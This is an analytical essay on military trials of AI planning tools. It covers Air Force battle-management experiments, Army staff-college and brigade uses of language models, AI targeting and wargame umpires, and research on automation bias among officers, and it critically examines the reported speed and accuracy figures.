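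Claude blamed the two-week deadline. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who then commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that some of the inaccurate decisions in the series occurred because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. A person would consider the weather without being told to. Adding weather data should fix that mistake, but the software could also lack other information, such as the state of a runway or a tanker's departure time.

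Officials also said that the software was about as accurate as people. That is compatible with Claude's account, since people write bad plans too, but at the same error rate a longer list contains more bad plans. One company's recommendations were about 70% valid. At that rate, ten software plans would include about three bad ones, and three human plans would include about one. Officials calculated that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the company's figure above 90%.

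Someone has to check the plans for bad ones. If an officer needs a minute per plan, checking all ten brings the total to 10 minutes and 8 seconds, only 1.6 times faster than the crew's 16 minutes. Checking just the top-ranked plan brings it to 68 seconds, about 14 times faster, provided that plan is sound. The ranking may therefore help a crew more than the extra plans do.

A long list can still help if it contains something the crew would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that to investigate an object he would automatically think of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, even though a satellite might do the job without putting anyone in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. His comments are a good argument for the software, but they also mean the human results partly reflect a gap in training.

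### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

DASH 3, held in September 2025, produced the most striking comparison of quality. The task was to build whole courses of action. Six companies and a military team supplied tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from ordinary ones, such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base, to stranger ones, such as an unexplained electromagnetic signal or a disabled Navy vessel adrift.

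According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best tool. Ohlund said the software could generate plans in under a minute and was "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. If that means 90% less time, it is a ten-fold gain, far below the 400-fold figure from two months earlier.

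In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained why the comparison was uneven. The organisers deliberately pushed the operators beyond their normal training, giving them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace, and kept them under constant time pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations best. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, although Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the group also included senior people. Because the usual networks and performance data are secret, everyone worked with unclassified substitutes.

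Some of this was equally new to the software. People and tools received the same 20 or so pages of background, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, the people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained all of it. That advantage would matter in war, because a crew in the first days of a large conflict would probably also face unfamiliar problems with too little time. DASH 3 is therefore fair evidence about a stressed crew working outside its specialty, but weak evidence about an experienced crew planning a routine airstrike.

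The data preparation is harder to excuse. Ohlund said the company behind the 97% score had "normalized all the data", adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into a form its software could use. The human crews' 19 minutes included any time they spent searching the background material, but the software's time excluded the programmers' work on that material. At the brigade's river, ammunition counts and enemy positions would change by the hour, so such a tool would either need specialists in the command post to prepare its data or have to prepare the data itself.

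The 97% also belongs to the best tool, whereas the human figure seems to cover the crews overall. The Air Force has not published an average for the tools. Picking the winner after the test inflates its score. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 93% on average by luck alone. Luck on that scale can't explain the gap between 97% and 48%, so the winning tool very probably did beat the crews on these problems. But a headquarters that bought one of the other tools might get much worse results.

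Viable outputs could still need work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented facts, which is encouraging because the tools had to follow the supplied data closely. The weather problem from DASH 2 remained unresolved. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays manually. Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather was important to the experiment, while Ohlund said it had not been a primary focus.

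DASH 3's main figures also compare software with people, but the Air Force intends to give the software to people. A crew using the best tool might catch its remaining bad plans or accept them out of automation bias. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### Chaining the tools together

MASH combined the three decisions from the earlier events into one sequence. In each run, three tools built by different teams worked one after another, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Members of the Space Force joined the crews, and the developers sat directly behind the operators and changed the software during the event.

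The link between the tools worked, but that doesn't mean any combination of tools will plan well. If each of the three tools were right 97% of the time, errors were independent and nobody caught any, about 91% of plans would be free of errors. At the 70% rate from DASH 2, only 34% would be. With a full set of 13 tools, each matching the DASH 3 winner's 97%, the figure would be 67%. An officer checking between steps would improve these results but would slow the planning somewhat.

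Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, gave the best-known result. A week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and with the tool it completed "five or six" in about the same time, or roughly 8 to 12 minutes each. This is one participant's estimate, the team had practiced for another week by then, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the extra taskings. Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory's part in the event, told Henley that the number and quality of the plans rose remarkably in the second week, but gave no figures. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way.

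Sochia's estimate may still be more useful to a headquarters than the 400-fold figure, because it seems to cover all the time a crew spent on a tasking, including reading and choosing.

The DASH event of July 2026 again used interchangeable tools. The developers had to automate recommendations for action against targets and generate courses of action quickly, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the scenario included supply problems and rules of engagement that changed during the run. Ohlund said the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to the ones commanders really face, but they are much harder to score because two competent officers may disagree about whether a plan is valid.

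Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that laboratory software measured the crew's performance in real time, with and without the companies' tools. The official account gives no figures for speed or accuracy. The developers could see the measurements after each trial, which helps them improve a tool quickly but also lets them tune it to whatever the laboratory measures.

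### How much one fast step helps

Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps, and making one step faster does little for a process that is mostly made of other steps. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times faster. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 13 steps takes five minutes and that a crew does them in order.

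| Change | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 min | 1.00 |
| One step 10 times faster | 60 min 30 s | 1.07 |
| One step 400 times faster | 60 min 1 s | 1.08 |
| One step 400 times faster, plus five minutes of checking | 65 min 1 s | 1.00 |
| Three steps 400 times faster | 50 min 2 s | 1.30 |

The difference between a ten-fold and a 400-fold gain is only 29 seconds. A rocket battery that moves 20 minutes after firing would escape whether the process took 65 minutes or 60.

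Real steps don't take equal time, and building a course of action may well be among the slowest. If it took up half of the 65 minutes, doing it ten times faster would make the whole process 1.8 times faster, and no improvement to that step alone could more than double the overall speed. By the same formula, the three automated steps in Sochia's report must have taken up at least 80% of the original time to make a tasking five times faster. Perhaps they did, or perhaps the taskings in MASH did not include most of the other ten steps.

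The table assumes that a crew finishes one plan before starting the next. If different people handle different steps, as on an assembly line, the slowest step limits how many plans the crew finishes per hour. Speeding up that step can greatly raise output until another step becomes the slowest, but the first plan would still arrive only a little sooner. The speedup would therefore help a headquarters with forty targets waiting more than one with a single target about to move.

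### What a fair test would need

A fairer version of DASH would report every score, the average and the range for both the tools and the human crews. It would include routine and unusual tasks, with battle managers experienced in each. Both sides would get the same data in the same condition, and any hours programmers spent cleaning it beforehand would count towards the software's time. Half the crews would start with the tools and half without them, so that the tools did not always benefit from the crews' practice. The final scenarios would be new to the developers.

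The most useful comparison would test people alone, software alone, and people using the software. A command post would use the third arrangement, which could perform better than either of the others or worse than the software alone.

Officers would then grade the plans without knowing who or what had written them. An assistant could first copy every plan into the same form and shuffle them, because a batch of ten neatly formatted plans would reveal that software had written them. Each plan would need several graders, since the planners who checked the grading of MA-Bench often disagreed with one another. If a tool's true score is near 90%, evaluators would need about 140 independent plans to measure it to within five percentage points. Variations on a single airstrike would not each count as an independent plan.

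The Air Force could publish much of this without much difficulty. It runs the events at an unclassified site with substitute data. It keeps the companies anonymous and lets them retain the rights to their software, but it could still release the problems, plans and grades, identifying each company only by a letter. Outsiders could then learn why 52% of the human plans in DASH 3 failed. A crew that chose a bad route and a crew that misread an unfamiliar spreadsheet would both have lost the point, but clearer data might have helped the second.

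## Trials in staff colleges and brigade training

The Air Force gave its crews specialised tools for one kind of decision at a time. The US Army has tried general-purpose language models on ordinary staff work, mostly at the Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which prepares majors for staff posts, but also with brigades in training. These trials resemble command post work more closely than benchmarks do, because officers had to brief, defend or carry out what the software drafted. But the measurements are much less rigorous, and in nearly every case the people who set up the software also judged how well it worked.

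### Two students against fourteen

In the college's most direct comparison, fourteen students did mission analysis by the usual methods, with minimal help from AI, while two others built AI agents and had them produce the same briefing. Thad Weist, who teaches tactics at the college, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student there, describe the test in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

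The pair worked on Vantage, an Army data platform built by Palantir. They considered making one agent for each staff function but settled on four.

- The Overall agent read all the scenario documents, the commander's guidance and the main doctrine manuals. It listed tasks, constraints, assumptions, shortages and risks, and wrote the running estimates.
- The intelligence agent read only the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine. It described the ground, templated the enemy, listed high-value targets and drafted a collection plan.
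- The Combined agent, which Weist and Kepley compare to an executive officer or operations officer, merged the work of the other two. It wrote a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for judging courses of action.
- The briefing agent turned everything into slides, without access to the original documents.

Weist and Kepley report that the fourteen students took about five hours and the two students took two, spending one of them setting up the agents. The larger team's listed times (4.5 hours of analysis, half an hour on slides and half an hour of rehearsal) add up to 5.5 hours. Five hours, which excludes the rehearsal, is probably the fairer figure because they list no rehearsal for the smaller team.

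The gap is far wider in hours of work, about 70 for the fourteen against four for the two. But the fourteen were there to learn, and by the end of the afternoon they had argued through the problem themselves, while the two had only a briefing.

Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one. They rated it 90% equivalent when they excluded the slides that relied on graphics, and rated the intelligence preparation alone at 30%. If the graphic slides also scored about 30%, they must have made up roughly half the briefing.

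A rating of 100% meant an exact match with the human products, so the scale measured resemblance. An agent that corrected a student mistake would score lower than one that repeated it. Weist and Kepley thought the agents wrote clearer and more concise problem and mission statements than the students did, but the scale could not reward that improvement. They also ran the test only once, in an afternoon, and did the rating themselves, so the scores are best read as two informed people's impressions.

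The briefing left out risk assessments. Weist and Kepley attribute this to gaps in the instructions. They may be right, but the Overall agent's duties included identifying risks, so it could have identified them and the briefing agent could have dropped them when making slides from other agents' summaries. Either way, the fault resembles the omissions that dominated MA-Bench, and a commander could easily miss it in a tidy set of slides.

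The intelligence agent scored low because it could not draw a map, although it described obstacles and enemy positions accurately in words and even gave instructions for drawing them. A battalion commander looking for a crossing site needs to see where the soft ground lies in relation to the road and the enemy's guns, which is hard to show in a paragraph. Weist and Kepley still conclude that the agent filled a gap in intelligence expertise. The restriction on what the agent could read is another reason to doubt that conclusion. If the river's depth appeared only in the engineer annex, the agent would not have seen it.

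The agents ran on 2025 models of the GPT-4.1 class. Newer models are clearly better at reasoning in words. According to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, panels at that college examined ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 on its capstone assessment in 2026, and no examiner failed any of them. Repeating the Leavenworth test today would probably produce better text, but an oral examination is weak evidence of whether a model can draw an obstacle overlay.

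### An exercise with no intelligence officer

Another group of students at the college had no intelligence officer for an exercise built around intelligence collection. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes how the group used Anthropic's Claude to help fill the post. Noll was a student in the group, and McConnell teaches at the college.

The students had to decide which of five plans the enemy was following while instructors gave them 40 reports, one at a time. The students prepared files of instructions and doctrinal examples for each product, such as a collection matrix. They also told Claude to cite its sources, and to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory. After each report, Claude assessed how the new evidence bore on the five plans and on the commander's decisions. It updated a spreadsheet about every ten reports, which the students then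 argued over.

By the end, Claude rated an envelopment in the east as 60–65% likely and a penetration further west as 30–35% likely. The students gave more weight to the heavy bridging equipment on the western route, since an enemy is unlikely to use scarce bridges for a diversion. They could have changed Claude's weighting but kept it as a contrary view.

Claude's final assessment showed where the evidence conflicted, which merged staff products often fail to do. It set out the troop movements that pointed east and the bridges, rockets and electronic surveillance that pointed west, and suggested that the enemy might be ready to exploit either attack. This was more useful to a commander than the 60–65% figure, which came with no explanation of how it was derived from the 40 reports.

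Noll and McConnell do not report which plan the enemy was following, so we can't tell whether the students or Claude interpreted the bridges correctly. The trial is more convincing about learning, because students who disagreed with Claude had to prove their point from the evidence, as a captain would with a sceptical major.

### Three orders at Fort Polk

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI during a rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, while battalions waited for its orders. Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026) report in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* that the brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. All three writers are captains on the brigade's staff, and Lajeunesse was also its innovation officer. They consider this much faster than most brigades manage at a training centre, but they give no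 times for other brigades or for their own staff without AI.

When the division's order arrived, an AI tool extracted the tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines. Officers checked them, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. A separate tool then drafted parts of the mission analysis, so the operations officer could bring a structured draft to correct to the briefing instead of marked-up notes.

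In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a complex defence into a headset for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers interrupted to add details. A transcription tool recorded the discussion, and thirty minutes later a language model had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted first draft of the brigade order. The three captains consider this the most important use they found, because officers usually express tactical ideas in speech, and the ideas lose something each time a tired officer rewrites them as doctrinal prose.

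The model replaced little of the planning. The staff had been working for about twelve hours before anyone put on the headset, and roughly ten hours of the 23-hour cycle remained after the draft appeared. They spent some of that time checking and refining it, and AI also helped with this by carrying each change into the timelines and matrices that depended on it. Even if the model had drafted the order instantly, the battalions would have received it only half an hour sooner.

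Unlike in the Leavenworth trial of the Combined agent, the brigade's executive officer still brought the staff's work together, and asked a model for hard questions to take into the synchronisation meeting. One was what would happen to the fire plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. Such questions are useful because they point to an assumption that somebody can check. If the brigade at the river crossed early, its own artillery might still be shelling the bank it had just reached. The captains call the tool a "staff coach", though they give no example of a question that changed a plan.

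Officers found wrong unit names in the drafts, phase lines in the wrong order, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Phase lines are lines on the map that units use to coordinate their advance, so swapping two of them could send a battalion into its neighbour's fire. The drafts also contained invented control measures (the named lines, points and areas in an order), which sounded plausible but did not exist in the original order. None of the errors came with a warning, a problem the captains call "hidden confidence".

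Section chiefs caught the mistakes because they refused to treat AI text as checked. This is encouraging, but the list can only include errors that somebody noticed. The captains do not count the errors or say how long officers spent looking for them, and that time would be the most useful number for another brigade. A wrong unit name takes seconds to correct, but finding it might mean reading the whole order against the division's.

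The brigade kept several tasks entirely for people. Officers wrote the commander's intent, developed the courses of action and chose the decisive operation, the part of the plan on which success mainly depends. Only people could authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. The captains want units to write such limits into their standing procedures before they adopt the tools. They also want the procedures to require one authoritative version of each product and a named person to check it. They say a brigade without these arrangements would be better off without AI.

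In the article, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the captains also note that their tools ran on a connected, unclassified network. An enemy would try to break that connection, so the captains recommend rehearsing the planning process with the tools switched off.

### Targets in under five minutes

The trial closest to the fires planner's role took place in May 2025, when the 41st Field Artillery Brigade tested CamoGPT during Swift Response, a multinational exercise. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center developed CamoGPT, a language-model system that runs on the military's secret network. *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo*, by Maxwell, Roger and Davis, compares CamoGPT's plans with those of human planners. Colonel Maxwell commanded the brigade.

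The pilot covered only artillery and rocket strikes on ground targets. Planners gave CamoGPT the enemy template, the list of high-payoff targets, the coverage of drones and other sensors, ammunition forecasts and the plan of manoeuvre. CamoGPT returned several courses of action, each with a ranked list of targets, the order of strikes, the sensors each strike depended on, and a forecast of the resupply needed.

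CamoGPT produced workable options in under five minutes, always faster than the planners. It also identified problems that a hurried staff might miss, including gaps in sensor coverage, strikes in an illogical order and points at which ammunition would run short. In the river crossing, for example, it could flag that the plan schedules fire on the rocket battery at 03:30, when the only drone that could confirm the target leaves at 03:00.

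The article's text gives a number only for speed. Maxwell and colleagues say the tool also reduced the staff's work and improved ammunition forecasts, but the text does not include the size of either gain or how often a supposed blind spot turned out to be real. That frequency matters because if a tool raises ten concerns and only two are real, the staff lose time on the other eight.

People still had to fit the strikes to the movement of friendly troops, plan deception and interpret the commander's intent. CamoGPT performed poorly with badly organised inputs and could not analyse terrain, so a plan might rank a battery's firing position highly even though the only track to it floods. The five minutes also left out much of the thinking, since the planners had already templated the enemy, chosen the high-payoff targets and written the plan of manoeuvre.

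The brigade has continued its trials. Maxwell and colleagues planned a further phase at a corps exercise in October 2025, with electronic warfare and space capabilities added. *AI on the Frontline* (Blanco, 2026), an Army video report, shows the brigade using AI for targeting at another exercise in March 2026. Messy inputs seem to have been a general problem. In Blanco's *The Brain of the Battlefield* (2026), Major Jeffrey Wilson, an analyst at the corps headquarters, warns that tools without carefully defined inputs and instructions risk giving inconsistent results or results nobody can act on.

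### AI as umpire

When a staff wargames a plan, someone has to decide the outcome of each clash. Officers usually do this with tables, dice and discussion, which is slow. On 12 November 2025, two student groups at Leavenworth, 32 officers in all, had an agent on Vantage decide the outcomes in a wargame of a joint task force campaign in the Indo-Pacific.

The officers typed each unit's task, purpose and location into a spreadsheet with a fixed format. They laid a lettered and numbered grid over the theatre and gave positions as grid squares because language models handle maps poorly. The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, supplies and intelligence. The officers then spent 60 to 90 seconds checking the result and correcting it if necessary.

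*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by the system's builders in Small Wars Journal, reports that the two groups using AI completed a combined nine turns in under three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two. The Army's official account, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), gives an average of about 20 minutes a turn. At that pace, nine turns would fill the three hours only if the groups played them one after another. If the groups played separately, each completed four or five, still at least twice as many as the other teams.

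In the sixth turn, the agent reported a fuel shortage at a staging base that the officers planning supply had not noticed. This is probably the best piece of evidence for the method, because fuel is easy to check and easy for a busy person to forget. The builders also report that the groups with AI identified 40% more risks and branches (alternative ways the plan might unfold), but they don't explain how they counted. Anyone who plays nine turns instead of two will meet more problems, so the extra turns may account for the whole increase.

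Their claim that hundreds of random trials inside each turn made the nine turns worth 900 also doesn't hold up. Repeating a clash with different luck can show how widely the results vary, but the staff makes its decisions only once per turn, and the purpose of the game is to learn from those decisions. They also don't describe any program that ran the trials, and a language model can generate an average loss of 25% with a spread of 5% without simulating anything.

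The officers repeatedly had to make the enemy more dangerous because the agent underestimated the size of missile salvoes and gave optimistic figures for losses. Weist and Kepley found the same bias in another wargame at the college, which they and a fellow student describe in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026). When they described every friendly action in detail, the results favoured the friendly side. For the next course of action they ran two agents side by side, and the staff found the results more realistic from the one that received only the main effort and key tasks. The model may favour the side it is given more detail about.

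The staff judged realism by what seemed right to them, and one turn showed the limits of that standard. A friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five companies. The agent's result left the battalion with 75% of its strength and the enemy with 40%, which the officers thought far too favorable to the battalion. The agent attributed this to the air support, attack helicopters and artillery, which the plan had made fully available. The officers had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have little effect.

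They ran the turn again with weaker support.

| Air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Weist and colleagues conclude that the test "proved" the agent's logic sound. The test shows that the agent's results moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, but the 75% figure could still be wrong, because a model's estimates can be consistently too optimistic. Some of the five-point differences could also come from ordinary variation between runs, since they report only one result for each combination. The officers did discover their own hidden assumption, but for that the agent's figure only had to be surprising enough to start an argument.

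### A corps headquarters run by one medical officer

Weist also used AI to play the higher headquarters in a two-week exercise in which 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division. A division in the field receives orders, intelligence and news of neighbouring units from a corps. In the exercise, one medical service officer with little experience of targeting or planning intelligence collection played the corps. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how an agent on Vantage supplied most of what the officer could not.

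The agent had the corps order, doctrine and the students' briefing slides, target lists and collection plan. It produced intelligence reports, strike damage assessments and daily updates on three divisions. When the organisers made a neighbouring division fall twelve hours behind, the agent wrote two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open between the divisions. It also added a mass migration that caused unrest in the rear, giving work to staff sections that exercises often leave idle.

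This job suits a language model better than most staff work because much of it is writing fiction. An invented rocket launcher would be a dangerous mistake in a real intelligence summary, but in a training scenario it becomes part of the story once the controllers accept it, as long as later reports agree with it. The damage assessments are more worrying because they told students whether their strikes had worked. If the agent was too generous, as the wargaming agents were with friendly forces, students would have learned that one strike is usually enough, and the officer in charge was badly placed to notice the error.

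The organisers fed the agent's earlier summaries back into it, and by the third day it was predicting the enemy's order of march, speed and objectives five days ahead. Weist calls this the exercise's most significant discovery. But the agent was also helping to write the enemy's story, so a forecast that matched later events would not show that it could predict what a real opponent would do.

The summaries also grew, from rarely more than three pages in earlier years to an average of 20 with the agent. Some of the new material was useful, such as revised commander's intent and changes to the allocation of air support. But at two minutes a page, an officer would need 40 minutes to read a summary that once took six. Weist offers no evidence that the students made better decisions with the longer version, and warns of "voluminous but shallow products" in the same article.

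Sifting a long document is realistic practice for a division staff, so the length could have had some training value if the organisers had planned for it. A simple check would be to give one staff a three-page summary and another a 20-page summary, hide the same important change in both, such as a bridge that can no longer carry tanks, and see which staff acts on it sooner.

### Whether AI should propose the plan

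The trials consistently found that language models draft staff text quickly. Almost as consistently, they found that the models struggle with maps. The mission analysis agents could not draw them, the November wargame needed a grid as a workaround, and CamoGPT could not analyse terrain. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* reports that Army War College wargamers had found a similar weakness in Scale AI's Donovan in May 2025. The problem depends partly on which tools an agent has, since COA-GPT already draws its plans on a map.

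Some of the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Weist wrote or co-wrote three of the college's reports and used the same platform in all of them. Scale AI, which wants the Pentagon to do much more wargaming with AI, concedes in a policy brief that the work so far has produced "too little comparative evidence".

Errors in fluent text are harder to deal with than missing maps, because the people most likely to want help are the least able to see them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four planning exercises at the Marine Corps' staff college during 2024–25, in which a small number of students had a language model. The students used it more when working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer was keen to consult it as a supply planner, but much less so on artillery. This is sensible, since a novice has more to learn from a general answer than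 an expert does, but an officer who would spot an impossible gun range at once might well accept an impossible fuel figure. At Fort Polk the section chiefs were checking drafts in their own fields, which probably explains a good part of their success.

The trials differ in whether AI develops courses of action. The Fort Polk brigade let AI extract, format and question, but its plans officer built every course of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer. CamoGPT proposed courses of action from the start. In the next version of Noll and McConnell's system, Claude will act as chief of staff and pass work to agents for each staff function, including one that develops courses of action. The U.S. Army's own laboratory built COA-GPT specifically to develop courses of action.

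Part of this disagreement is about scale. CamoGPT arranged strikes within a plan that officers had already made, whereas a brigade's course of action determines where the main attack goes and how much danger each battalion faces. A commander could reasonably let an agent arrange strikes and still choose the course of action himself or herself, but the two tasks are harder to separate in practice. At Leavenworth the agents proposed no courses of action, but the Combined agent wrote the criteria for judging them. If those criteria reward speed over protecting the force, they favour the single fast crossing before anyone has proposed it.

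Lajeunesse and colleagues call the limited role of AI in this step "the most important finding from the rotation", but the brigade set that limit itself. The plans officer never asked for an AI course of action, so nobody could compare one with the officers' plans. The limit may still be right for the reason Wilcox and Metcalf give, that officers should own the plans they brief, but that reason would apply even if the AI's plans were better.

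Chapa and Cantu prefer to require teams to use AI at set points, including when they compare courses of action. Without such a requirement, the Marine students used the tool mainly in mission analysis and less in later steps, often because they preferred to ask one another. Those who kept using it rated its later answers more highly, but they may have been the students who already liked it. A brigade could combine the two approaches by applying Canter's rule to this step, so that officers finish their own courses of action before they ask a model for any. The brigade would then find out whether the model had proposed a crossing site that the officers had missed.

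## How officers respond to machine advice

All of these trials relied on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. People can fail at this in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject machine advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

Trusting machine advice too readily and wrongly rejecting it can both kill people. A fires officer with automation bias might approve a strike on a wood because the target list labels it a rocket battery. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates the opposite failure with the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress,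 rejected the identification.

### Two exercises at the Army War College

On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame about the Pacific. One team had Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI. Because of lessons from earlier games, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the plan looked sound but ignored limits on the team's resources. The players noticed this thirty minutes into the game, and one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." They write that the team's bias delayed the correction and nearly made it lose the game.

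The team had anchored on the plan, meaning that this first proposal shaped all their later thinking. A confident colonel's whiteboard sketch could have had the same effect. The player's remark is better evidence of automation bias, because it came after the team had found the flaw.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, students on the basic course for Army strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Taiwan wasn't mentioned in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output. When a person and a tool miss the same thing, they don't disagree, so nobody notices. But Donovan probably didn't cause the omission, since the lead facilitator said students had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it dropped out of the news. The students also ended up with a far less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended, so they were capable of overruling it.

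Anecdotes like these can show that a failure is possible and roughly how it unfolds, but not how common it is or whether the machine caused it. Answering those questions would require matching teams working on the same problem without AI. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each participant had ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. Participants gave an answer, usually got a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and a note described the adviser as either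 extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those in the middle, and 22% for the most familiar. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. These rates include both good and bad changes, so they measure reliance rather than error.

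In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample aged 25 or under who had attended university. This time they distinguished right advice from wrong, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
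| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The second row is more useful because the first also counts trials where the advice was right. In both rows, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. The cadets had also done better during practice, answering 77% correctly against the public's 52%, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this.

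The third row, which suggests that people rejected almost half of the correct advice, probably overstates the rejection rate. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, makes about 524 trials, and the published total is 516. Random advice on a two-way choice would have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those trials, so the total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the experiment is decent evidence about automation bias but poor evidence about aversion to AI advice.

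Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when a note described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it did not. The "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to the label, though Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-judged trust. Responding to a label is sensible if the label is accurate, so a brigade would need to know who tested the adviser and on what.

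The largest of these experiments with military personnel found aversion to machine advice. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

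This finding seriously challenges the common assumption that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system produces. But the study compared two sources of advice rather than testing whether people catch mistakes. A reviewer who approved 95% of human recommendations and 90% of machine recommendations would show algorithm aversion while still approving nearly everything. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

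Neither bias appeared in an Australian experiment. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets watch clips as the gunner of a remote weapon and decide whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. Some clips had labels imitating an AI that recognises objects, such as a rifle or a camera, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, though an experiment with only 81 people could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also told the cadets that the labels might be inaccurate, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether.

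The Australian cadets could see the person and the West Point cadets could check the wings, but an executive officer reading a merged order at 02:00 can't see the enemy and may not have time to open the annexes. None of these experiments tested how people respond to a language model's prose, or whether they notice a machine's omissions, the main failure in MA-Bench. The experiments show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but they are a poor guide to how often a tired staff would miss something in a polished draft.

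### What officers say about trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated invented military AI systems whose features varied at random. Trust averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes, and more when people kept some control and international rules applied. These preferences are reasonable, but officers in the survey were told how precise each system was, and a fires planner looking at a single recommendation usually doesn't have that figure.

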